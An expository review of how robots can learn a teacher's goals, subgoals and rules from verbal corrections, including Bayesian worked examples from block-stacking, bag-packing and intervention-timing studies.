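# Verbal corrections during robot teaching as evidence of the teacher's intent

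## What is a verbal correction, and what could it be evidence of?

Robots that handle objects in homes and workplaces still make mistakes that bystanders can see at once and often point out. A verbal correction is something a teacher says while a robot is acting, or just after, to tell it that its behaviour is wrong and usually what to do instead, such as "no, open the bag first". The teacher can be anyone who wants the job done a certain way, engineer or not. The correction can change what the robot does immediately. Engineers can also keep it and train the robot on it, and then it matters whether the correction was evidence of one clumsy movement or of the way the teacher wants the whole job done.

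### A robot packing a bag

In *Yell At Your Robot* (Shi, Hu and colleagues, 2024), a two-armed robot packs a marker pen, a tape holder and a sponge into a small ziploc bag. The tape holder has about two millimetres of clearance, the sponge may need to be squeezed, and an item left in the wrong place blocks the next one. A person watching might say "move a bit to the left" when the gripper comes down beside the pen, or "use the sponge to open the bag wider" when the mouth of the bag sags shut.

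A robot's policy is the rule it uses to choose actions from what it observes, and is usually a neural network. This robot has two policies. The high-level policy chooses the next step and outputs it as a short sentence, such as "pick up the bag". The low-level policy uses that sentence and the camera images to produce the joint movements. Both learned from demonstrations, which are recordings of a person doing the task, in this case by steering the robot's arms.

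A subgoal is a state the teacher wants reached on the way to the goal, such as the bag being open or the pen being inside it. The subgoal structure is all the subgoals she has in mind, with their order, grouping and the constraints on them. For the bag, the structure might require the mouth to be open before anything goes in and each item to be clear of the mouth before the next is added, but allow the items to go in in any order.

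*A Computational Model for Situated Task Learning with Interactive Instruction* (Mohan, Kirk and Laird, 2016) describes a table-top robot that is told to "store the blue cylinder" but has not learned the verb "store". It asks for the goal, and the instructor answers that the cylinder is in the pantry and the pantry is closed. The robot now has the goal but still cannot act, so it asks for a step, and the instructor says "open the pantry". The pantry has to be open partway through the task but closed at the end, so someone who saw only the end state would miss this subgoal. This is one reason to want evidence from the middle of a task.

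### Where the mistakes come from

Behaviour cloning is the simplest way to learn from demonstrations. It trains a network to predict the demonstrator's action from each recorded observation. But the recordings contain only situations the demonstrator got into. *A Reduction of Imitation Learning and Structured Prediction to No-Regret Online Learning* (Ross, Gordon and Bagnell, 2010) shows that a policy that errs with probability ε on the demonstrator's situations can make as many as T²ε mistakes over a task of T steps. With an error rate of 1 per cent and a task of 100 steps, the worst case is 100 mistakes, compared with the one expected if mistakes did not compound. They compound because the first mistake puts the robot somewhere no demonstration went, and the next takes it further.

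Their remedy, DAgger (short for dataset aggregation), collects expert help in the situations where the robot's own mistakes lead it. The robot runs its current policy, an expert gives the right action for each situation it reached, and the policy trains again on the old and new data together. *An Introduction to Deep Reinforcement and Imitation Learning* (2025) describes the expert's job as deciding whether they agree with the robot's action and, if not, what it should have done.

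People are poor at saying what action they would take when their answers have no effect on the machine. *HG-DAgger* (Kelly, Sidrane and colleagues, 2018) points out that drivers steer by feeling the car respond, and it proposes a human-gated version of DAgger. The expert watches, takes over when she thinks it necessary, and keeps control until she hands it back. Only the stretches she drives are added to the training data. On a simulated road full of stationary cars, policies trained this way learned faster and more steadily than those trained with DAgger or behaviour cloning, measured by how often the car collided or left the road. The paper defines the takeover as the point where the car leaves the set of states the expert judges safe, so its timing is evidence of her standards even before she turns the wheel.

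A verbal correction is like a takeover, except that the person speaks instead of taking the steering wheel. Both respond to a situation that the robot's own behaviour produced, often one that nobody thought to demonstrate or describe. For both, a condition from Gao, Gautam and colleagues (2026), in *Physical AI*, applies. Pooling interventions into the training data helps only if they are accurate and cover the failures that matter.

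Speech became a practical way to correct robots partly through vision-language-action models (VLAs). A VLA starts as a network trained on images and text. Engineers then fine-tune it (train it further) on robot data until it maps camera images and a sentence to movements. *π0.7* (Ai, Amin and colleagues, 2026) describes a model with about five billion parameters that accepts two sentences at once, a task such as "clean the kitchen" and a current step such as "open the fridge door". Either a high-level policy or a person in the room can supply the step. The person's words then change what the robot does without changing the network. Gao and colleagues note that whether those words have any effect later depends on how they are stored.

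### What people correct

Corrections differ in what they address, and most of the confusion about what they reveal comes from lumping them together.

| What it addresses | Example | Bearing on subgoals |
|---|---|---|
| The behaviour as a whole | "stop" | Something is wrong; no word on what |
| A movement | "a bit left" | Indirect: the current step is probably the right one |
| A target | "the other cup" | Changes the object and leaves the sequence alone |
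| A missing or misordered step | "open the bag first" | Direct: names a subgoal and often its place |
| A general rule | "don't carry drinks over my laptop" | A constraint on many steps, now and later |
| A preference | "more chocolate in mine" | Concerns the goal; the steps may stay the same |

Movement corrections give the least evidence of the teacher's intent. A robot holding a book learns nothing about bookshelves from "Tilt down a little bit!", the example in *No, to the Right* (2023). *What Can One Sentence Fix?* (Kwon, Ortega-Kral and colleagues, 2026) converts "move down more in 1 to 2 seconds" into a machine-readable format that has an axis, a direction, a size and a time window, but no place for an object or a step. Still, a teacher who fine-tunes a grasp presumably wants the grasp, so the correction is weak evidence that the step itself is right.

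A target correction can follow from an ambiguous instruction or from the operator's own mistake. In *Language-Conditioned Reinforcement Learning to Solve Misunderstandings with Action Corrections* (2022), an operator says "reach the cuboid" when two are on the table, and then "sorry, the blue cuboid" when the robot goes for the red one. In another case, the operator names the wrong cuboid by mistake and has to correct the instruction. There, the robot correctly carried out an instruction the operator didn't mean to give. Targets can also be places. *Repairs in a Block World* (2024) collected 795 dialogues between people and an error-prone simulated robot, with 629 corrections of which block to move and 635 of where to put it.

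Corrections of steps are the most direct evidence of subgoal structure. Metz, Lindner and colleagues (2024), in *Mapping out the Space of Human Feedback for Reinforcement Learning*, imagine an owner who tells a household robot to stop what it is doing and use the vacuum cleaner first. The owner has named a step and put it ahead of another. Rules apply beyond the situation in which they are given. "Don't spill coffee on my laptop!", from *Flexible Language-Guided Representation Editing for Adaptive Robot Behavior* (2026), conveys what to avoid and, to anyone who knows about laptops, why. Knowing the reason would let a robot extend the rule to the tablet next to the laptop.

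Corrections are harder to classify in practice than in a table. For example, "Use the sponge to open the bag wider" sounds like a step in the task, but it may be a recovery subgoal that is needed only because the robot let the bag close, and that the teacher doesn't consider part of the task.

Kwon and colleagues' results suggest how often a watcher would need each kind of correction. They ran two VLAs on 90 simulated tasks and sorted the 133 instruction-model pairs that failed. In about half, the policy misread the task, usually by taking a phrase like "the middle bowl" to mean the middle of the camera image instead of the middle of the row on the table. In roughly a quarter, it picked the wrong object outright. In a little under a quarter, it had the right target but judged the movement badly. In only 5 to 7 per cent, it finished the first subgoal and abandoned the second. If people's corrections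 matched these failures, they would mostly name targets and seldom mention a step. However, one annotator did all the sorting, and the proportions surely depend on the length of the task. When the same researchers had a real robot fold a shirt and stack boxes, it never got past one step.

People also say many things that are not corrections. *Human strategies for correcting 'human-robot' errors during a laundry sorting task* (2025) counted 7,729 stretches of speech, three quarters of them from the participants. Statements made up 41 per cent, questions 26 per cent and affirmations 13 per cent, and there was markedly more of all three when the sorting went wrong. A system that treated every utterance after an error as an order would often be wrong.

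### Neighbouring ways to teach

In upfront narration, the teacher describes the task or its steps before the robot acts, for example "pick up the book and insert it into the bookshelf", so she has to imagine the performance she is describing. In live narration, she names each step aloud just before she demonstrates it, as the operators in the bag-packing experiments did into a microphone. These words label her own behaviour and don't respond to a mistake.

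Coaching means talking the robot through a task step by step while it acts. Physical Intelligence's *π0.7* (2026) gives the example of an air fryer the robot had no demonstrations for. When told only to load a sweet potato, the robot managed part of the job after some false starts, and it did much better with an instruction for each step. Coaching and correction overlap, since a coach will also object when a step goes badly, and the company has used the phrase "coaching with corrections" for a different training method. An instruction such as "open the drawer" is coaching if the teacher says it because that step comes next, and a correction if the teacher says it because the robot was about to do something else.

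Physical corrections, in which a person pushes the arm or takes over the controls, are also prompted by what the robot is doing. *Enhancing Goal Inference via Correction Timing* (2026) defines correction as a person intervening during execution to change the robot's ongoing motion and help it succeed. A push gives the exact amount of movement, which a phrase like "a bit" leaves open, but it is a poor way to convey a reason such as "because the laptop is there".

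A teacher who says only "good" or "no" judges the behaviour without suggesting an alternative. Metz and colleagues class this as evaluation and verbal corrections as instruction. They also treat corrections as relative, because a correction compares a better behaviour with a worse one that the person has just observed. They class rules as description, a third category, so a rule that someone blurts out at a mistake fits both instruction and description, though it is still a correction if we go by when it was said.

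### Intent, and why behaviour does not settle it

A workable definition of the teacher's intent is the goal, subgoals, order and constraints that she would endorse if she saw them written down afterwards, with time to think and the facts at hand. *Artificial Intelligence, Values and Alignment* (2020) similarly distinguishes what a person's behaviour reveals she prefers from what she would want if she were rational and informed. The operator who named the wrong cuboid shows why the second is the better target. Nobody observes endorsement directly, so an experimenter who wants to know whether a robot inferred the right subgoals has to ask the teacher.

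A person's actions alone do not establish her intent. Suppose a demonstrator always puts the pen in the bag first. The order may matter to her, or the pen may always have been nearest. More recordings of the same table will not distinguish these explanations, but rearranging the objects would help. Armstrong and Mindermann (2017), in *Occam's razor is insufficient to infer the preferences of irrational agents*, found a deeper problem that rearranging the objects cannot solve. They model a person as a reward function R, which scores every action in every situation, and a planner p, which turns R into behaviour π, so that p(R) = π. Even if an observer knows π perfectly, for any reward function there is some planner that produces exactly that behaviour. The person may value exactly the actions she takes, want nothing and act from habit, or want the opposite and always choose the worst option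 by her own standards.

Armstrong and Mindermann argue that preferring the simplest explanation doesn't identify the right one, because those three odd explanations are among the simplest, simpler than the sensible one in which a person has wants, habits and lapses. To get further, the observer has to assume something about how people turn wants into actions, and observation alone cannot supply that assumption.

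Speech is behaviour too, so it gets no exemption. What it has in its favour is that the needed assumptions are fairly safe: people mostly object to things they do not want, and mostly mean the usual thing by their words. Bayes' rule shows where such assumptions enter. It says that the probability of an intent, given what the teacher said, is proportional to how probable the intent was beforehand multiplied by how likely she would be to say those words if she had it:

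P(intent | words) ∝ P(words | intent) × P(intent)

How strongly a correction indicates what the teacher wants depends on the robot's model of the teacher, as an example with invented numbers shows. Suppose the robot starts with a 50 per cent probability that the teacher cares whether the tape holder goes in before the sponge. It reaches for the sponge and she says "no, tape first". If a teacher who cares about the order would say this 80 per cent of the time, and one who does not would say it 10 per cent of the time, the probability that she cares rises to 89 per cent. If she is fussy and would say it 40 per cent of the time even when she does not care about the order, the probability rises only to 67 per cent.

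This leaves two questions. The first is what a robot can justifiably infer from a correction beyond the requested movement. *Knowing When to Yield* (2026) treats factual or procedural claims in corrections as hypotheses until observation supports or contradicts them. Kwon and colleagues, whose system replays a correction without learning from it, call it an open problem whether a policy can retain what a correction expresses and apply it in other situations. The second question is whether corrections are better evidence of the teacher's intent than what she said beforehand. Upfront narration covers the whole task, and she can take her time over it. A correction is short and addresses a single mistake, but she gives it after seeing what the robot does on its own.

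## What can a robot infer from the words of a correction?

A robot packing a bag reaches for the pen and its teacher says "no, open the bag first". The robot can infer from the "no" that no plan she would accept has it reaching for the pen at that point, and from the rest that the reach was wrong because the bag should already have been open. If she had said "open the bag first" before the robot started, it would have known the same step but had no action of its own to compare with her words. The comparison helps because most sentences have more than one meaning, and often only one of them explains why the last action was wrong.

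### A correction has to be true and has to contradict something

The linguists Nicholas Asher and Alex Lascarides developed a theory of discourse coherence, or how the utterances in a conversation connect. Each utterance relates to what came before, for example by explaining it, elaborating on it or correcting it, and a listener who recognises the relation learns more than the words alone convey. Appelgren and Lascarides (2020), in *Interactive Task Learning via Embodied Corrective Feedback*, take two conditions on corrections from this theory. The content of a correction must be true and must negate some part of what it corrects. If one person says "Mary ate the last sandwich" and another replies "No, it was Tom", the reply denies that it was Mary but accepts that somebody ate it.

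A robot's teacher corrects an action rather than a sentence. Although nobody meant the action as a message, *Processing Embodied Conversation for Interactive Task Learning* (Rubavičius, 2025) follows Hunter, Asher and Lascarides in treating it as something a speaker can respond to.

The robot should look for different things in the scene after an instruction than after a correction. The instruction "Put a red block on a blue block" implies that the table has a red block and a blue block, so a robot that doesn't know the colour words can look for examples of them. The correction "No, that should be a blue block" implies that the block the robot just used is not blue. If the robot took the correction as a description of that block, it would wrongly learn that the block's colour is called blue.

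### One sentence, two rules

Appelgren and Lascarides wrote *Learning Plans by Acquiring Grounded Linguistic Meanings from Corrections* (2019) with warehouse packing in mind. They report that Amazon wants the label on the left of any package that contains batteries. A robot cannot guess a convention like that from common sense, and a warehouse has too many of them for an expert to list beforehand, but the expert would notice a label on the wrong side.

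They replaced the packages with ten coloured blocks on a simulated table. The learner has to stack all the blocks, and it can put one block on another and take it off again. It receives each block's colour as three numbers, but it has no colour words and is not told which rules the tower must obey. The teacher is also a program. Whenever the learner makes a move that it would have to undo to finish a legal tower, the teacher objects, for instance with "no, red blocks should be on blue blocks".

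That sentence could express either of two rules:

- Red-needs-blue (R1): ∀x. red(x) → ∃y. blue(y) ∧ on(x, y). Every red block must sit on a blue block, but a blue block can carry anything.
- Blue-needs-red (R2): ∀y. blue(y) → ∃x. red(x) ∧ on(x, y). Every blue block must have a red block on top, but a red block can sit on anything.

A speaker might show which rule they mean by stressing one of the colour words, though perhaps not reliably. Appelgren and Lascarides took stress on "red" to indicate red-needs-blue in 2019 but blue-needs-red in 2020.

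Their learner instead works out which rule would make the objection coherent. Let a be the action, u the utterance, G the set of rules in the teacher's goal, and V(R, a) the statement that action a violates rule R. Then:

Corr(a, u) ↔ (R1 ∈ G ∧ V(R1, a)) ∨ (R2 ∈ G ∧ V(R2, a))

The teacher corrects the action with this sentence exactly when one of the two rules is part of her goal and the action violates that rule. These are Asher and Lascarides's two conditions.

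An action can violate a rule directly or indirectly. Suppose the learner has put block o₁ on block o₂. The direct violations are:

- V(R1, a) ↔ red(o₁) ∧ ¬blue(o₂), a red block on something that isn't blue
- V(R2, a) ↔ ¬red(o₁) ∧ blue(o₂), something that isn't red on a blue block

In an indirect violation, the tower is still legal, but the learner can no longer finish it. If the learner puts a yellow block on a blue one and more red blocks than blue ones remain on the table, some red block will have no blue block to sit on. That violates red-needs-blue even though no red block has moved. The teacher points at the tower after a direct violation and at a block that can no longer be placed after an indirect one. The learner needs this gesture to tell the two apart, because putting a red block on a yellow one violates red-needs-blue directly and can also violate blue-needs-red indirectly, if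 it uses up a red block that a blue one needed.

The rules describe finished towers, but they also constrain the order of the steps. Towers are built from the bottom up, so if every red block must sit on a blue one, the blue block has to be placed first. The learner can therefore infer the order from a sentence that mentions only colours.

### The same words before and after a mistake

The following example shows how much the timing of the sentence matters. It uses Appelgren and Lascarides's definitions and considers only direct violations. Before the teacher speaks, each rule has a probability of 0.10 (the figure they used in 2020) of being in her goal, independently of the other. The block the learner moved is red with probability 0.9, and the block beneath it is blue with probability 0.2. These colour probabilities are invented.

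Suppose first that the teacher says "red blocks should be on blue blocks" before any block has moved. If she is truthful, her goal includes at least one of the two rules. The prior probability of that was 1 − 0.9 × 0.9 = 0.19, so each rule now has a probability of 0.10 / 0.19 ≈ 0.53, and the learner has no reason to prefer one over the other.

Now suppose she says it as a correction. The learner builds a Bayesian network, which is a diagram of uncertain facts with arrows showing which depend on which. It observes the colour numbers of the two blocks and the fact that a correction occurred. It has to infer six yes-or-no facts: whether the upper block is red, whether the lower one is blue, whether the action violated each rule, and whether each rule is in the goal. Six such facts make 64 combinations, and the definitions above give 60 of them a probability of zero. Four remain:

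| Upper block | Lower block | Rules in the goal | Probability |
|---|---|---|---|
| red | not blue | R1 only | 0.9 × 0.8 × 0.1 × 0.9 = 0.0648 |
| red | not blue | R1 and R2 | 0.9 × 0.8 × 0.1 × 0.1 = 0.0072 |
| not red | blue | R2 only | 0.1 × 0.2 × 0.9 × 0.1 = 0.0018 |
| not red | blue | R1 and R2 | 0.1 × 0.2 × 0.1 × 0.1 = 0.0002 |

They sum to 0.0740. Dividing the rows that contain each rule by that total gives:

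P(R1 | correction) = (0.0648 + 0.0072 + 0.0002) / 0.0740 ≈ 0.98

P(R2 | correction) = (0.0072 + 0.0018 + 0.0002) / 0.0740 ≈ 0.12

The red-needs-blue rule is now almost certain, while the blue-needs-red rule is barely more likely than it was at the start. The learner adopts any rule with a probability above 0.5, so it adopts only the first. After the upfront sentence, it would adopt both and then avoid building good towers.

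The result depends little on the prior but heavily on what the learner can see. With the prior of 0.01 that Appelgren and Lascarides used in 2019, the correction would still give the two rules probabilities of about 0.97 and 0.04. If the learner could only guess each colour with even odds, the correction would leave both rules at 0.55, hardly better than the upfront sentence. The correction's extra information therefore comes from the words and the scene together, and a robot with poor vision would get little of it. A more careful upfront sentence, such as "every red block must sit on a blue one, and blue ones can carry anything", would also have settled the question.

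### Learning the rule and the word "red" together

The learner also uses the same four rows to update its beliefs about colours. The upper block's probability of being red rises from 0.90 to 0.97, and the lower block's probability of being blue falls from 0.20 to 0.03. The learner keeps only examples above 0.7, so it stores the upper block as an example of red with a weight of 0.97. It judges how red a new block is by how close the block's colour values are to those of the stored examples. Each correction it interprets improves its idea of "red", which makes the next correction easier to interpret.

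At first this loop has nothing to start from because the learner has never heard either word, so the learner asks a question such as "is the top block red?". If the top block is red, the action must have violated red-needs-blue directly, and the block below is not blue. If it isn't red, the action violated blue-needs-red, and the block below is blue.

In their 2020 experiments, Appelgren and Lascarides gave the learner 50 different goals and had it build from 50 sets of blocks for each. They compared how often the teacher had to correct this learner and two simpler ones. One of the simpler learners used only the teacher's "no" and pointing, and the other carried nothing over from one set of blocks to the next.

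| Rules in the goal | Carries nothing over | "No" and pointing | Whole sentence |
|---|---|---|---|
| One limit on a colour, one colour pair | 200.4 | 75.1 | 15.1 |
| Two colour pairs | 241.8 | 100.0 | 25.7 |
| Three colour pairs | 288 | 126 | 38 |

Using the whole sentence, rather than only "no" and pointing, cut the number of corrections by 70 to 80 per cent. This is good evidence that the reason in a correction helps the learner much more than the objection does, at least under these conditions, which were generous. The simulated teacher was never wrong or late, and the researchers wrote by hand the table that turns each sentence into its candidate rules. The learner that used language could also ask about colours without its questions counting against it, whereas the learner without language had to test its guesses by risking another mistake.

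The learners also differed in what they knew at the end. In 2019, when the goal had a single rule, the learner that used language ended with exactly that rule, while the other had collected 25 rules about categories with names like C15. Both had some grasp of the teacher's goal, but she could read and check only the language learner's rule.

People also refer back to earlier corrections. Appelgren and Lascarides (2019), in *Coherence, Symbol Grounding and Interactive Task Learning*, added the correction "no, that is wrong for the same reason", which ties two mistakes to a single rule, so the colours of all four blocks have to fit that rule. This helped most when the goal contained both red-needs-blue and blue-needs-red. In the 2020 version of the experiment, corrections in that case fell from 17.7 to 11.8 per goal. Because each rule had a low prior, the learner had tended to explain everything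 with one rule, and the back-reference helped it infer both. For other goals the typical gain was close to zero.

A correction can imply more than is practical to work out. "No, you can only have three red blocks in a tower" implies that the tower already held three before the latest one. When the goal included two such limits, a learner that used this fact needed 7.7 corrections, compared with 11.7 for one that considered only the top block. But when the learner also had to reason about the colours of all the blocks still on the table, it ran out of memory on roughly a million combinations.

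### "No, gently"

Teachers often leave out the condition that makes an action wrong. A robot wiping a table should press hard on marker ink and go gently over spilled almonds, but a teacher who sees the almonds scatter is likely to say only "no, gently". Appelgren and Lascarides (2023), in *Learning Manner of Execution from Partial Corrections*, studied an abstract version of this problem in which the learner sees a coloured shape and chooses the speed, energy and direction of a curve.

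Suppose a robot sees a red square, acts slowly, and hears "no, do it quickly". The teacher could be objecting because the robot should act quickly for red squares, for anything red, or for any square, and the correction alone doesn't show which rule is right. The robot keeps a count of the evidence for each rule, α, and against it, β, and takes α / (α + β) as the rule's probability. If both counts start at an invented value of one, the correction raises the probability of all three rules to 2/3. If the robot then acts slowly on a red heart and the teacher says "yes", the rule for anything red drops to 1/2 and the other two stay at 2/3. A "yes" for a slow action on a blue square would also lower the rule for any square to 1/2, leaving the rule for red squares as the most probable.

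Even a complete correction doesn't identify what the robot got wrong. Appelgren and Lascarides, in the conference abstract of the same work, list three possible sources of error behind "no, wipe almonds gently and slowly". The robot may not have recognised the almonds, may not have known the rule, or may have thought its wiping was gentle when it wasn't. The robot learns something new about what the teacher wants only if it didn't know the rule. In the other two cases, it already had her intent right.

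Over 100 situations, when the teacher always gave the condition, the learner that used the words needed 5 corrections on average, and a learner that used only "yes" and "no" needed 10. When the teacher left out the condition in about half the cases, the first learner needed 11 and the second 16. The two sets of tasks were not equally hard, since a learner acting at random got 16 corrections in one and 31 in the other, so these figures don't show that partial corrections double the number of mistakes. There were only five trials of each, and the simulated teacher had to mention every relevant colour in at least one complete correction, because otherwise the learner would have lacked a category such as "red" with which to state the rule.

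### Words the robot has never heard

Corrections often bring in new words, and the coherence conditions help here too. In an example from Rubavičius, the teacher asks for "the two granny smiths" in the basket, the robot picks up another apple, and she says "No. This is a golden delicious." Because the correction is true, the apple is a golden delicious. Because it corrects the pick, the apple is not a granny smith, or there would have been nothing wrong with picking it up. If o is the apple, the robot can conclude:

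goldenDelicious(o) ∧ ¬grannySmith(o)

The robot has one example of a kind of apple whose name was new to it. It also has one counterexample for granny smiths, the kind it was asked to find, although the teacher did not mention them in the correction.

What a robot can infer from a correction depends on the action being corrected. Suppose a robot is told to put a cube in front of a cylinder, and the teacher says, "No. This is a sphere." If the robot has just picked up an object, it can infer that the object is not a cube. If it has just put something down in front of an object, it can infer that the object behind is not a cylinder. A robot that recorded only the teacher's words could not draw either conclusion.

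A correction that explains how things differ can teach a learner more than one that only gives the right name. In *Interactive Acquisition of Fine-grained Visual Concepts by Exploiting Semantics of Generic Characterizations*, Park, Lascarides and Ramamoorthy (2023) had a simulated teacher correct a learner's answers, not its movements, when it confused types of wine glass. They scored how well the learner ranked true examples of each type above the others, with 1 as perfect. With five types of glass and 60 mistakes to learn from, a learner that heard only "this is not a burgundy glass" scored 0.36, and one that also heard the right name scored 0.43. One that was also told how the types differ, for example "brandy glasses have short stems", scored 0.58.

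The score rose to 0.68 when the learner also used what the teacher had implied. She had been asked how brandy and burgundy glasses differ and had said that brandy glasses have short stems, so burgundy glasses presumably don't. The learners already knew fairly well what stems and bowls look like, and they couldn't have used the teacher's reason without that knowledge.

These corrections improve the robot's understanding of words without changing the goal. The teacher wanted two granny smiths in the basket before the robot made its mistake, and she still does.

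### When what the teacher wants comes in degrees

A tower either obeys a rule or breaks it, but much of what teachers care about is a matter of more or less, such as how far a cup should stay from a laptop. Roboticists often write such wishes as a reward function that adds up weighted features of the robot's path:

r(path) = θ₁ × feature₁ + θ₂ × feature₂ + …

The features might be distance from the laptop and path length, and the weights θ measure how much each one matters to the teacher. A correction is noisy evidence about the weights.

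Jeon, Milli and Dragan (2020), in *Reward-rational (implicit) choice*, put many kinds of human feedback into one formula of this type. They treat the person as choosing from a set of options, which may include saying nothing, and as more likely to choose an option the better the behaviour it leads to:

P(c | θ) = exp(β · r(c)) / Σ exp(β · r(c′))

Here r(c) is the reward the person can expect from option c under weights θ, and the sum runs over all the options c′ she had. β measures how reliably she picks the best option. She chooses at random when β is zero and almost never errs when it is large.

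Suppose, with invented numbers, that a robot is about to carry a cup over a laptop, and the teacher can stay silent or say "go round it". If she cares about the laptop, going round is worth 2 points more to her than going over. If she doesn't, it is worth 1 point less, because it takes longer. With β = 1, she would speak up with probability 0.88 if she cares and 0.27 if she doesn't. If the robot starts by treating both cases as equally likely, her correction raises its probability that she cares from 0.5 to 0.77. With β = 3, the probability after the correction would be 0.95. As β increases further, the model approaches the tower builder's assumption that a teacher never objects without cause.

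*QuickLAP* (Abi Nader, Lee and colleagues, 2025) applies the idea to people who push the robot and talk to it at the same time. The words give the reason for the push, which the push alone leaves unclear. For example, a push away from the laptop also lengthens the path, and "watch the laptop" shows which of these effects the person wanted. The robot uses Bayes' rule to infer the weights θ from the push and the words together.

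A language model estimates from the sentence which features the person is talking about and which way her preferences on them differ from the robot's current guess. QuickLAP combines these estimates with the push in a single update formula that is fast enough to use while the robot is moving.

In simulated driving and robot manipulation, QuickLAP cut the error in the learned reward by more than 70 per cent compared with learning from pushes alone and with simpler ways of combining pushes with words. Participants in user studies found QuickLAP easier to understand and preferred the behaviour it learned. Those comparisons show that words add a lot to a push, but not how well words would work alone. The results from real people are still useful because they agree with those of the tower experiments, which used only a simulated teacher.

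### What the inference takes for granted

All of this assumes that the teacher and robot agree on which action the teacher is correcting. In the block world, each move is a separate event and the teacher speaks before the next one. A real arm moves continuously, and by the time someone has said "no, red blocks should be on blue blocks", it may be holding a different block. The robot would then apply an accurate correction to the wrong pair of blocks, and could learn both a wrong rule and a wrong example of "red". Appelgren and Lascarides (2021), in *Symbol Grounding and Task Learning from Imperfect Corrections*, therefore designed their learner to allow for the possibility that a correction does not refer to the latest action.

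The inference also assumes that the robot's candidate meanings include the one the teacher intends. The 0.98 in the worked example is the probability of red-needs-blue given that she meant one of two general rules. But people also make one-off requests. If the robot also considers a third candidate, "this red block should go on a blue one, just this once", with the same prior of 0.10, the probability of a correction becomes 0.72 × 0.19 + 0.02 × 0.10 = 0.1388. Red-needs-blue then falls to 0.0722 / 0.1388 ≈ 0.52, although the words and the scene are unchanged. If the teacher made the same objection to a different red block, with the same colour probabilities, red-needs-blue would rise to about 0.91, because the alternative would now need two separate one-off requests.

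Coherence can separate two meanings of a correction only if the last action was wrong under one but not the other. "Open the bag first" might mean that the bag must be open before anything goes in, that it must be open before the pen goes in, or that it has sagged shut and needs opening again. Reaching for the pen is a mistake under all three, so the robot cannot tell from the correction alone whether it has learned a step of the task or only a recovery subgoal.

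## What do the timing of a correction and the teacher's silence add?

The timing of "open the bag first" can help the robot tell whether the teacher is describing a step of the task or a recovery. If she speaks as the robot first reaches for the pen, with the bag still closed, opening the bag is probably part of the task. If she said nothing as the robot put the pen in the open bag and spoke only after the bag sagged shut, she is probably asking for a recovery. What she responds to and what she lets pass are good evidence only if she watches closely and speaks promptly.

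### When people step in

*Human-in-the-Loop Imitation Learning using Remote Teleoperation* (2020) reports that people tend to take control when a robot handling objects struggles to enter a bottleneck, and give control back once it is through. With the bag, this might mean taking over while the robot tries to get the tape holder into its mouth. The timing of takeovers therefore helps a robot locate the hard parts of a task.

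Korkmaz and Bıyık (2025), in *MILE*, express the decision to intervene as a formula. Someone who sees a robot arm moving quickly towards a jar on the edge of a counter compares what she would do with what she expects the robot to do, and steps in if the difference is worth the effort:

P(intervene) = Φ(value of her action − expected value of the robot's action − effort)

Φ is the cumulative normal curve, which turns any number into a probability and zero into 0.5. As an invented example, suppose stepping in takes 1 point of effort and saves 2 points if the jar is glass but 0.5 if it is plastic. The teacher would step in with probability Φ(2 − 1) = 0.84 for the glass jar and Φ(0.5 − 1) = 0.31 for the plastic one.

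The formula uses only information from the present moment, which Korkmaz and Bıyık list as a limitation. In *Q-OIL*, Teegavarapu, Poddar and colleagues (2026) had eight people supervise a simulated robot on three tasks. The robot's actions were about as good when people took over as when they didn't. The difference was that people took over after the robot had stopped making progress or had lost ground. If speech works the same way, a teacher's "no" may refer to several seconds of fumbling and not just to the movement she interrupts.

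People also differ in how long they wait before intervening. Jiang, Sikka and colleagues (2026), in *Influence of Operator Expertise on Robot Supervision and Intervention*, asked 27 people to supervise a simulated robot exploring tunnels. People who knew more about robots gave the robot more time to recover before intervening than novices did. Only five participants counted as experienced, but the result suggests that a teacher who stays silent for a few seconds could either approve of what the robot is doing or be waiting to see whether it recovers, depending on the teacher.

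### Guessing the goal from the moment of a correction

*Enhancing Goal Inference via Correction Timing*, by Wang, Wang and Fitzgerald, tested whether the timing of a correction helps a robot work out what the person wants. Participants corrected the robot by hand, so applying the results to spoken corrections is an inference.

Each of the 120 participants spent an hour watching a robot arm put blocks of different shapes into holes of matching colours. They could grab the gripper and move it at any time. They believed the robot was learning from them, but it followed planned paths, some of which led slightly off target or to a hole of the wrong colour. The study produced 7,435 episodes and 3,585 corrections. The analysis used only the first correction in each trial.

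The researchers first trained a neural network to predict when a person with a given goal would intervene. At each moment, the network received seven measurements of the robot's motion, such as how directly the gripper was heading for the goal, how steady its velocity was and how easily an observer could tell where it was going. It was better at predicting whether people would step in than a network given only a measure of the path's efficiency, and usually better at predicting when. Leaving out the distance to the goal mostly improved the predictions, so people may pay more attention to how the robot moves than to how far it has left to go.

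They then compared three ways to estimate the goal g from a correction at time t, when the robot was following a planned path ξ:

- WHEN uses only the timing: P(g | t, ξ) ∝ P(t | g, ξ). A goal is more probable if someone who had it would have been likely to intervene at that moment.
- WHERE uses only the position: P(g | r) ∝ P(r | g), where r is the point at which the person lets go of the gripper. Early in a correction, the robot predicts r from where the person grabbed the gripper and which way they first moved it.
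- COMBINED uses both: P(g | t, r, ξ) ∝ P(t | g, ξ)^α × P(r | g)^(1−α). The researchers set α to 0.8, which gives timing most of the weight.

In an example with invented numbers, a teacher who wants the blue hole would intervene at this moment with probability 0.10, and one who wants the red hole with probability 0.02. The first tug on the gripper favours red by 0.6 to 0.4. If both holes were equally likely beforehand, WHEN gives blue a probability of 0.83, WHERE gives it 0.40 and COMBINED gives it 0.77.

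At the start of a correction, COMBINED came closer to the true goal than either of the others when the data excluded corrections made in the last tenth of the robot's path. With those corrections included, it did worse than WHERE. In these late corrections, people grabbed the gripper so near the hole that its position already revealed the goal. Timing also added nothing once the robot knew where the person had let go, because that position revealed the goal in much the same way.

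A sentence that names the step is the closest spoken equivalent to the release point. If the comparison holds, timing should help most when the teacher has said only "no", and little once she has said "open the bag first". But a robot may keep moving while someone talks, so speech may not mark a position as exactly as a hand on the gripper does. The goals in this study were positions on a board, so the results don't show whether timing would help a robot infer an order of steps.

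### Silence as assent

If a teacher corrects every mistake as soon as it happens, her silence means that the last action was acceptable. Appelgren and Lascarides designed a tower-building learner that uses silence this way. If it puts a green block on a blue one and the teacher says nothing, it can conclude that either green blocks must go on blue ones or no rule constrains green blocks.

In the worked example of the red and blue blocks, the learner can learn from the teacher's silence after moving a block that is probably red onto one that probably isn't blue. The probability that red-needs-blue is in the goal and a correction is due is 0.0722, so the probability that the rule is in the goal and no correction is due is 0.1 − 0.0722 = 0.0278. The overall probability that no correction is due is 1 − 0.0740 = 0.9260. If the teacher stays silent, the probability of the rule falls from 0.10 to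 0.0278 / 0.9260 ≈ 0.03.

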